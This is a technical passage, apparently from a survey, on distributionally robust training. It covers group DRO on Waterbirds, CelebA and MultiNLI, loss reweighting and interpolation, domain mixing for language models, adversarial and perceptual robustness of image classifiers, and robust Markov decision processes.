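### Updating the group weights

Training uses small batches of data, so the group losses are noisy, and an earlier algorithm that switched to the worst group at every step was unstable in Sagawa and colleagues' tests. Their algorithm instead keeps a weight for each group and changes it gradually. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is training on the average loss), write the update as

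$$q_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{q_g\,e^{\nu R_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\nu R_h}},$$

where $R_g$ is the current loss of group $g$ and $\nu$ is a step size. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. The numerators are 0.61 and 1.66, so the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The program then takes a gradient step on the model's parameters, using these weights for the two groups' losses.

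If the losses stayed the same, the next update would give weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If the model instead improved on the second group until both losses were 0.4, the weights would remain at 0.27 and 0.73. The weights therefore depend on past losses as well as current ones. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss of the average model over $T$ steps approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The running time differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

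### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so only 56 images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can use these words as a shortcut for predicting contradiction.

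Sagawa and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on large general datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The strong penalty applies to the squared size of the network's weights and is 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Early stopping means training for one pass through the images instead of 50 or 300.

| Dataset | Regularization | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
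|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
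| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, so almost no loss remained on any example and reweighting had little effect. The failure appeared only on new images, where accuracy in CelebA's worst group fell from about 100% to 41%. Waterbirds was a partial exception, since group DRO helped there even without extra regularization.

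A strongly regularized network cannot fit every training example. Waterbirds on land contribute only about 1.2% of the average loss, so ordinary training, which minimizes that average, does little to fit them. With the strong penalty, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 36% on the training images and 21% on the test images, compared with 97.5% and 84.6% for group DRO. Regularization alone therefore lowered accuracy on the smallest groups, and it helped only in combination with the worst-group objective.

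Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. For $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images but only 0.03 for one of 3,500. Used with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

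A simpler method gives every group the same fixed weight. After a wider search over settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weights don't account for some groups being harder to fit than others.

For convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimizes a weighted average of the group losses for some fixed set of weights, which corresponds to Wald's least favorable distribution. Sagawa and colleagues showed that such weights may not exist for neural networks. Suppose only three models are available, and their losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third model has the lowest worst-group loss, but for any fixed weights, one of the other two has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so no choice of weights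 selects the third.

These accuracies also depend on how the researchers chose the settings. They tuned them on a validation set with group labels, and for Waterbirds they built one in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

### Why a divergence ball does not protect small groups

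Training against the worst distribution in a divergence ball doesn't require group labels, which take work to collect. But Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that for classification, this method often produces the same classifier that is best on average.

With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the adversary can only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. How much it can move depends on the radius and the error rate, but not on which examples the classifier gets wrong. For a chi-squared radius of 0.5 and an average error rate $e$, the worst-case error rate is

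$$e+\sqrt{0.5\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 100%. This always increases with $e$, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error.

Suppose 5% of photographs show dusk and the rest show daylight. Classifier A is wrong on 6% of the photographs in each group. Classifier B is wrong on 2% of the daylight photographs and 62% of the dusk photographs, for an average of 5%. The divergence adversary can raise the error rate to about 23% for A and 20% for B, so DRO over this ball selects B. Group DRO selects A because its worst-group error is 6%, compared with 62% for B.

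In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues proved that even then, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the DRO solutions include the classifier with the lowest average error. With finite data and a single-output model, DRO training can settle only at points where minimising the average of a steeper loss could also settle. The steeper loss gives more weight to examples with high losses. The resulting classifier may differ from the ordinary one, but the steeper loss does not target any particular group and makes training more sensitive to outliers.

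As a remedy, Hu and colleagues let the adversary change only the shares of groups chosen by the user, within a divergence limit that Sagawa and colleagues later dropped. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error over changes in the groups' shares was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for the divergence ball and 22.5% for the group version. The average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a dataset of satellite images, the group version had a higher average error than ordinary training, and its worst-case error was no lower.

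### When the weights stop mattering

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO does little once a network fits all its training data. Zhai and colleagues proved a version of this for every method that repeatedly reweights the training examples and minimizes the weighted loss. These methods include group DRO and CVaR but not adversarial training.

The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. One gradient step with step size $\eta$ is

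$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters, whatever the weights $q_i$ are. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters that these steps can reach fits every label. The weights can therefore change the path and speed of training, but not the parameters it converges to. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five of them zeros. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

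They extended the result to very wide neural networks trained for a long time, provided that each example's weight settles at some positive value. A penalty on parameter size changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to prevent a nearly perfect fit, which agrees with the experiments on CelebA. The main doubt about the extension is that it covers networks that behave almost like linear models throughout training, and practical networks may not. Experiments are consistent with the extension, however, since larger deep networks respond less to loss weighting than smaller ones, according to the literature review in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

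Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the problem in classification comes from the loss function rather than the number of parameters. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins even after a classifier fits all its data.

Suppose a common example and a rare one have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ that must add up to 100, and the rare example is weighted 9 times as heavily. With an exponential loss, training minimizes $e^{-m_1}+9e^{-m_2}$, and the best margins are 48.9 and 51.1. They differ by $\log 9\approx 2.2$ for any total, so the difference becomes a smaller fraction of the total as it grows. If the loss is $1/m$ instead, training minimizes $1/m_1+9/m_2$. The best margins are then 25 and 75, and the rare example's margin is three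 times as large for any total.

Wang and colleagues kept training networks after they reached perfect training accuracy, using a small sample of CelebA and pictures of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1. Reweighting had little effect with cross-entropy but raised test accuracy with the slowly falling loss, which beat cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. On the cats and dogs, another adjusted loss beat the slowly falling loss by about 2 points, but only after an extensive search for its settings. Reweighting can therefore work despite the impossibility results, which show that it needs a suitable loss, strong regularization or early stopping.

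Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why stopping early helps in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. In their simplified model of a network, how quickly the network learns a distinction depends on how many examples show it. If common classes have 10 times as many examples as rare ones, the model learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ times as fast. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the speeds equal, but training ends at the same point with or without them.

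A small network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each, behaved much like the model. With the ordinary loss, it distinguished the common classes by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With a reweighted loss, it had improved on all four by about step 70. Stopping at that point preserves the advantage of reweighting, which disappears with further training.

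### Domains absent from training

Most of these experiments test models on the training groups in new proportions. In domain generalization, the test data come from an environment absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied none of the training images. The new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the known ones, so a low worst-group loss across the known hospitals does not guarantee a low loss at the new one.

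Two collections of datasets have become standard tests of such methods. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz created DomainBed, and Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created WILDS from shifts that occur in real applications. According to Zhai and colleagues, results on both show that in most cases no method for distribution shift outperformed training on the average loss, and that early stopping didn't change this significantly. Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds are thus a poor guide to its usefulness on other datasets. In Waterbirds, the researchers created the misleading correlation themselves and could define the groups to match it.

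Zhai and colleagues recommend more training data, data augmentation or a better starting point from pretraining, since these affect where training ends up even when reweighting the examples does not. Robey later reported state-of-the-art domain generalization in medical imaging, molecular identification and image classification. One of his methods learns how images change from one domain to another and uses these transformations in training, so it does more than reweight existing images.

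### Unknown groups and outliers

Imprecise group labels can still be useful. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

Other methods infer which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This relies on early mistakes being concentrated in the neglected groups. The Waterbirds results suggest that they often are. After one pass through the training data, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classified only 7% of the training images in its worst group, compared with 86% overall.

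Like any reweighting by loss, these methods can give extra weight to mislabelled examples as well as to neglected cases. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a method called DORO reduces this problem by discarding a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. Suppose a training set of 1,000 examples contains 50 genuine rare cases with a loss of 2 and 10 mislabelled examples with a loss of 8. Half of the 2% of examples with the highest losses are then mislabelled, and discarding the top 1% first removes those ten. If there were no labelling errors, the same rule would discard ten of the genuine rare cases.

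Named groups limit this problem because a mislabelled example affects only its own group's average. But in a group of 56 examples, one mislabelled example with a loss of 8 still adds about 0.14 to that average.

### Language models

In language model training, the groups are often sources of text, such as books, websites and computer code. DoReMi, a 2023 method by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, trains a small proxy model with group DRO to find a weight for each source. The weights then set the proportion of each source in the training data of a much larger model.

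Raw loss would be a poor guide here, because some text is hard for any model to predict. DoReMi therefore compares the proxy's loss on each domain with that of a reference model. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.5 on one domain and 2.0 on another, and the reference model has 3.4 and 1.5. The second domain gets more weight despite its lower loss, because the gap between the models is 0.5 rather than 0.1, which suggests more room for improvement. This is similar to using regret rather than loss for agents, with the reference model standing in for the best achievable result. The objective doesn't guarantee that the domains on which a small model lags are also the most useful for training a large model.

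*TiKMiX* (2025) estimates how much each domain helps on a set of validation tasks and chooses new weights for the next stage of training, instead of using a worst case or a fixed mixture. The weights are meant to produce balanced improvement across tasks, a large total gain and a diverse mixture.

Group DRO can also help when a model learns from preferences, usually from people's choices between two responses. Suppose 80% of users prefer short answers, 20% prefer long ones, and nothing in the prompt reveals which kind is asking. A model trained on the average loss assigns a probability of 0.8 to the short answer being preferred, which gives a log loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO leads to a probability of 0.5, as in the example of the two identical rooms, and a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Only information about the user can reduce this worst-case loss. Shyam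 Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues applied group robustness to preference learning in 2024.

Recent work on language models has run into the same two difficulties as the earlier work on images. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives more weight to groups whose losses stay high, and tests this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method worked best with strong regularization, which reduced the differences between the groups' losses on validation data. Without it, the extra weight can lead the model to memorize the difficult groups, as happened with CelebA.

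The other difficulty is noise. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* concerns a student model that learns from several teacher models' feedback on its own outputs. The feedback is noisy enough to make ordinary DRO unstable, so the method combines DRO with ideas from robust statistics. One is the median of means, which averages the data in separate blocks and takes the median of those averages, so that a few extreme values distort only the blocks that contain them.

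## How narrow the uncertainty sets are

The usual $\ell_\infty$ ball in adversarial training is narrow even though it holds an enormous number of images. With a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about $10^{3780}$ images. Nearly all of them look like the original with faint static. The ball contains only about one in $10^{3618}$ of all possible images of that size.

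Most ordinary changes to a photograph lie outside the ball. Suppose a white dog with a brightness of 230 stands in front of grass with a brightness of 60. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along the dog's outline by 170 levels, 21 times the limit of 8. A small rotation does much the same. Better lighting that raises brightness by 10% moves a value of 200 to 220, which is also outside the ball, although a rise of up to 8 levels everywhere stays inside. A sticker that hides nine of the 1,024 pixels is usually outside, and so is a new background. Only experiments can show whether robustness inside the ball carries over to these changes.

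### Transfer between kinds of perturbation

Some kinds of robustness conflict with each other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple task with two labels, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature usually equals $y$. Each of $d$ weak features has variance 1 and a mean of only $\eta y$, but together they are informative. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary that may change every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse the means of all the weak features but barely affects the strong one. An $\ell_1$ adversary whose absolute changes may sum to 2 can reverse the strong feature but barely affects the weak ones.

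With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.02$, a classifier that sums the weak features has an accuracy of 97.7% on clean inputs, 97.6% under the $\ell_1$ attack and 2.3% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attack but always fails under the $\ell_1$ attack.

No combination of the features does better on average. The $\ell_1$ adversary can give inputs labelled 1 exactly the distribution that the $\ell_\infty$ adversary gives inputs labelled −1. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the two error rates average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for $\ell_\infty$ changes paired with small shifts and rotations.

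Real images need not behave like this, and in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments the conflict was milder when the developer knew the attacks in advance. A CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 4 brightness levels was 71.0% accurate under that attack. When the adversary could instead shift an image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees, whichever was worse for that image, accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached 65.7%.

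An adversary could still lower that network's accuracy to 56.0% by combining a fraction of the permitted rotation and shift with the remaining fraction of the pixel budget. Mixing attacks from two norm balls adds much less damage. For a linear classifier it adds none, because the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage from each attack and can't exceed the larger one.

The worst result was on the easiest dataset, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Separate networks can withstand $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks reasonably well, but a single network trained against all three had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. Part of the reason was gradient masking. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network learned to ignore values below a threshold. This lowered its training loss because a gradient search with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ limit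 could no longer find a direction that raised the loss, but attacks that don't use gradients still succeeded.

Testing one strength of each attack can hide such conflicts. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore used 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven strengths each, on full-size photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. Training on strong elastic deformations, which bend the picture, generally raised accuracy against strong deformations and lowered it against all four other types. Training on $\ell_2$ attacks transferred better, giving slightly lower accuracy than $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against the other types.

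### Learned distances and unforeseen attacks

Instead of adding attacks one by one, a developer can try to include every change that people would not notice. Nobody can write down that set exactly. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated it with a distance computed by a neural network. The program passes two images through the network, normalizes the activations in each layer, and takes the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists of numbers:

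$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss over all images within a chosen radius of each example, measured by a learned distance. In about 14,000 judgements, online participants said whether an altered image looked different from the original. The learned distance correlated strongly with their answers across seven kinds of attack, with a correlation of 0.94 for the best network.

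The table gives the percent accuracy of networks trained in five ways on 100 ImageNet classes. Warping moves parts of the image slightly, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that image compression uses. "All five" is the share of images classified correctly under every attack to its left. The perceptual attack searches the learned set directly.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
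|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Warping | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training used none of the first five attacks, but the resulting network still did far better against all of them together. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally noticeable changes can differ greatly in their $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ distance from the original, so an $\ell_p$ ball that covered them all would be too large to train on. In the learned distance, they are about equally far from the original.

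In the last column, the best network on CIFAR-10 was only 9.8% accurate under the perceptual attack, even though the attack used half the training radius. A broad set has limited value if the training search can't find its worst members or the network can't learn to resist them. The perceptual set also leaves out visible changes that don't alter the right answer, such as a brightly patterned sticker next to the object.

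Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness in a training set $S$ says anything about a larger set $T$. They split a classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final layer, and defined the variation of the features as

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Bigr].$$

The worst-case loss over $T$ exceeds the worst-case loss over $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The developer can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so the bound is useful only if low variation over $S$ implies low variation over $T$.

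A feature extractor that varies little over $S$ can still vary a lot outside it. For example, if $S$ contains only the original image, every extractor has zero variation over $S$. Dai and colleagues proved that, for $\ell_p$ balls and linear extractors that don't shrink some directions far more than others, variation over $S$ and variation over a larger set grow in proportion. They don't know whether this is also true of neural networks, and they warn that the bound can be loose.

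Penalizing variation over $S$ during training helped in practice. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against a union of stronger $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, warping and recolouring attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. These are large relative gains, but the networks still misclassified most attacked images.

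*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a later benchmark, examined whether the choice of pretrained network also matters. It adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small classification tasks using $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4 brightness levels, then tested them on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and on 11 common corruptions, such as snow, blur and image compression. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, and TRADES did better overall than training on perturbed images alone. How far robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training therefore depends partly on features the network learned before adversarial training.

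### Natural distribution shifts

All the corruptions in that benchmark are synthetic. A program adds snow to a photograph taken in good weather, whereas a real winter also changes the light, the animals and the places people visit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a 2020 finding by Rohan Taori and colleagues that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural shifts. It also cites 2021 work that found a much stronger correlation when the tests included a wide range of corruptions. Neither result shows that training on an $\ell_\infty$ ball helps with natural shifts. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats robustness to PGD attacks and robustness to new backgrounds and drawing styles as separate goals, and measures each.

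*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that adversarial training can even make a classifier rely more on a misleading background. The effect appeared with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training, and with $\ell_\infty$ training when the misleading feature was on a larger scale than the genuine one. A plausible explanation is that small pixel changes can hide the shape of a beak but can't remove a lake, so the lake becomes the more dependable signal during training.

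Wang and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can also have the opposite effect. They fitted a linear classifier to clean data, perturbed the data against it, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then tested the second classifier on data in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. Reliance on the misleading feature fell when its correlation with the label was moderate, or when the genuine feature was easier to separate into two classes.

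Suppose the genuine feature averages 2 in the direction of the correct label. The misleading feature averages 2 in that direction for 75% of examples and 2 in the wrong direction for the rest, so its overall average is 1. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 0.5 lowers the two overall averages to 1.5 and 0.5. The misleading feature's average falls from half of the genuine feature's to a third, so a classifier fitted to the perturbed data relies on it less.

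Now suppose the genuine feature averages only 1, while the misleading one averages 3 in the right direction for 95% of examples and 3 in the wrong direction for the rest, which gives an overall average of 2.7. The same adversary subtracts 0.5 from each average, leaving 0.5 and 2.2. The misleading feature goes from 2.7 times as strong as the genuine one to 4.4 times, so the classifier relies on it more. Subtracting the same amount from both features reduces the weaker one by a larger proportion, even when the weaker one is genuine.

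Wang and colleagues used artificial data, and their simulations of standard adversarial training behaved like the two-step version. The theory shows that the direction of the effect depends on the data, but not which case is typical of photographs. It also gives no reason to expect that training against perturbations within a pixel ball will make a model robust to data from a new hospital or country.

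### The sets side by side

The table compares the sets for image classifiers with the set in Richens and Everitt's theorems.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Limit | What the set never contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training and TRADES | Every pixel value | The label and each example's share of the data | Often 8 of 255 levels | One-pixel shifts of sharp edges, new backgrounds |
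| Training on several attack types | Pixel values, position, angle | The label and each example's share | For example 4 levels, or 3 pixels and 30 degrees | New objects, new backgrounds |
| Perceptual adversarial training | Anything that changes a network's activations only slightly | The label and each example's share | A chosen learned distance | Conspicuous stickers, new backgrounds |
| DRO with a KL or chi-squared ball | Each example's share | The examples themselves | A chosen divergence | Inputs absent from the data |
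| DRO with a Wasserstein ball | Inputs, some more than others | Usually the labels | A chosen average distance | Large changes to most of the examples |
| Group DRO | Each group's share | The mix of examples within a group | None | New groups, altered inputs |
| Mixtures of local interventions | Every variable, including labels and hidden causes | The list of variables and the utility function | None | New variables, new goals |

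A local intervention on a single pixel value can map each of the 256 levels to any level, which gives $256^{256}$ possibilities, more than $10^{616}$. At most $17^{256}$ of these, about $10^{315}$, move every level by at most 8. The theorems also cover interventions on the causes of the picture, such as the weather or the kind of animal in front of the camera. A pixel ball excludes any of these that noticeably change the image.

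### Invariance and adaptation

The sets also differ in kind, and the argument below is that this makes adversarial training a worse fit for Richens and Everitt's premise than the difference in size suggests. Adversarial training might seem to meet a small part of that premise, because they list adversarial robustness and moved objects among the shifts that interventions can produce. The argument is not theirs and rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

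Adversarial training holds the correct answer fixed while the input changes, so it rewards invariance, or giving the same answer throughout the set. Richens and Everitt's proof requires decisions that adapt to the shift, because it relies on the point at which the best decision changes. In the painkiller example, that point was $q=1/3$, where $q$ is the share of patients cured only of disease X. Suppose the observer sees only populations in which $q$ is between 0.5 and 1. The doctor gives the drug in all of them, so the observer can conclude only that $p$, the probability of disease Y after X alone is cured, is at least 0.4. If no shift in the set changes the best decision, the observer can put limits on the probabilities but can't determine their values.

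The training data may also lack the information that adaptation requires. Suppose a quarter of the plants in a region have damaged leaves, and a fungus infects 90% of these plants and 10% of the others, or 30% overall. The fungus might damage the leaves, or damage might let the fungus in. Both explanations fit the figures equally well. Then hail damages every plant's leaves, a local intervention. If the fungus causes damage, 30% of plants are still infected, and the best guess for each plant is "uninfected". If damage lets the fungus in, 90% become infected, and the best guess is "infected".

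An agent that satisfied Richens and Everitt's premise would guess correctly under either explanation. Adversarial training and DRO around a single distribution can't do this, because they use only the sample and a preset rule for altering or reweighting it. The sample and the rule are the same whichever way the causation runs, so each method produces the same classifier under both explanations, and that classifier is wrong under one of them, whatever the radius. Richens and Everitt argue more generally that learning for new environments contains "a hidden causal discovery problem", which data from one distribution can't solve without further assumptions.

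Data from several environments can in principle solve this problem. If some of the plants had already been through a hailstorm, their infection rate would show which explanation was right. Group DRO can use such data when its groups are environments. But it trains one classifier to have a low loss on every group, whereas the agent in the theorems knows which shift has occurred and can make a different decision for each shift.

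A local intervention may change a pixel using only that pixel's own value, so a perturbation chosen using the label is not local. PGD computes each pixel's change from a gradient that depends on the other pixels, the label and the network's weights. TRADES leaves the label out of its search but still uses the other pixels, so its perturbations are not local either. Adding one fixed pattern to every image would be local, because each pixel changes by a set amount, and so would adding a pattern chosen at random from a list.

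Richens and Everitt's set does cover the result of an attack in one sense, because its mixtures can produce any distribution, including the distribution of altered images and labels that PGD creates for a given network. An agent with low regret under every mixture would also have low regret on that distribution, provided it knew which mixture applied. But a network that resists PGD may still have high regret under mixtures that PGD never produces.

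Some of the premise carries over. Moving an object or dimming the light is a local intervention if position and lighting count as variables, and training on such changes can reward adaptation when the task calls for it. For example, if a network must report where an object is, a shift of three pixels changes the right answer by three pixels. Invariance can also contain causal information. If a classifier still identifies birds correctly after researchers replace only the background, that is evidence that the background has little or no effect on the species, because a strong effect would have changed the right answer.

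### Generating larger shifts

Generative models offer a way to include changes that no simple distance describes. Robey replaces the ball with a learned model of natural variation, a network $G$ that takes an image and a setting $\delta$ and returns the same scene under different conditions, such as other lighting or weather. In its worst-case form, training then searches over the settings:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(\theta;G(x,\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

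This set can include the effect of a snowstorm, which changes nearly every pixel by far more than 8 levels. The search is also easier, because $\delta$ can have a few dimensions instead of thousands. Robey reused models learned on one dataset to train classifiers on another, so a developer doesn't have to collect snowy pictures for every task.

The set can contain only the kinds of variation that $G$ has learned. A model trained on pairs of sunny and snowy scenes has no setting for a cracked lens. Errors in $G$ also affect training, because a search for high loss tends to pick settings where $G$ generates unrealistic pictures.

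A more basic limit is that $y$ stays fixed here, as with learned distances. Both approaches extend invariance to more changes without requiring the classifier to adapt. To train adaptation, the generator would have to supply the new correct answer along with the new input. For the plants, it would have to produce both pictures of leaves after hail and the right infection rate, which requires knowing which way the causation runs. The developer would already need the causal knowledge that the training was supposed to produce. A simulator's program contains that knowledge and computes the consequences of every change, so reinforcement learning can use sets of environments in which the best decision changes.

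## Choosing training environments by their worst case in reinforcement learning

The theory of worst-case training in reinforcement learning began with problems small enough for a program to list every state and find the worst case exactly. For larger problems, researchers train an adversary alongside the agent.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It then moves to a state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

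In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities for each state and action belong to a set $U(s,a)$. The value $V(s)$ is the largest expected discounted reward that the agent can guarantee from $s$ onwards. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in U(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\bigr].$$

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.75, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. Another action leads to a state worth 7 for certain. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, the first action has the higher estimated value, 7.5 against 7. But if the true probability could be as low as 0.6, the first action's worst-case expected value is only 6, so the second action is better under the robust equation.

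In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), Iyengar proved that this equation gives the correct worst-case value under a condition called rectangularity. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui had written a similar equation for routing aircraft, but according to Iyengar, their 2002 report did not prove that the equation's solution was the worst-case value. The equation is practical because the adversary's choice becomes a separate small optimization problem for each state and action (*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, 2026). A program can solve it by starting from any guess for the values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so for $\gamma=0.9$ the error falls at least a hundredfold in 44 rounds.

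Iyengar tested the method on random stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to collect a reward and stop or accept a penalty and continue. He built the sets from statistical confidence regions around estimated probabilities. Like most DRO sets, they shrink as data accumulate. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimates were exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states. Iyengar called these tests preliminary.

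### What rectangularity assumes

Rectangularity means that the adversary's choice for one state-action pair does not limit its choices for any other. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) also describes a weaker version, in which the adversary chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can limit each other.

Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without either version, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. In the proof he presents, only one state gives a reward, and the adversary tries to delay the agent's return to it. Because the constraints link the states, the worst case is a tour that visits every state exactly once, if the permitted moves allow one. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known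 NP-hard problem.

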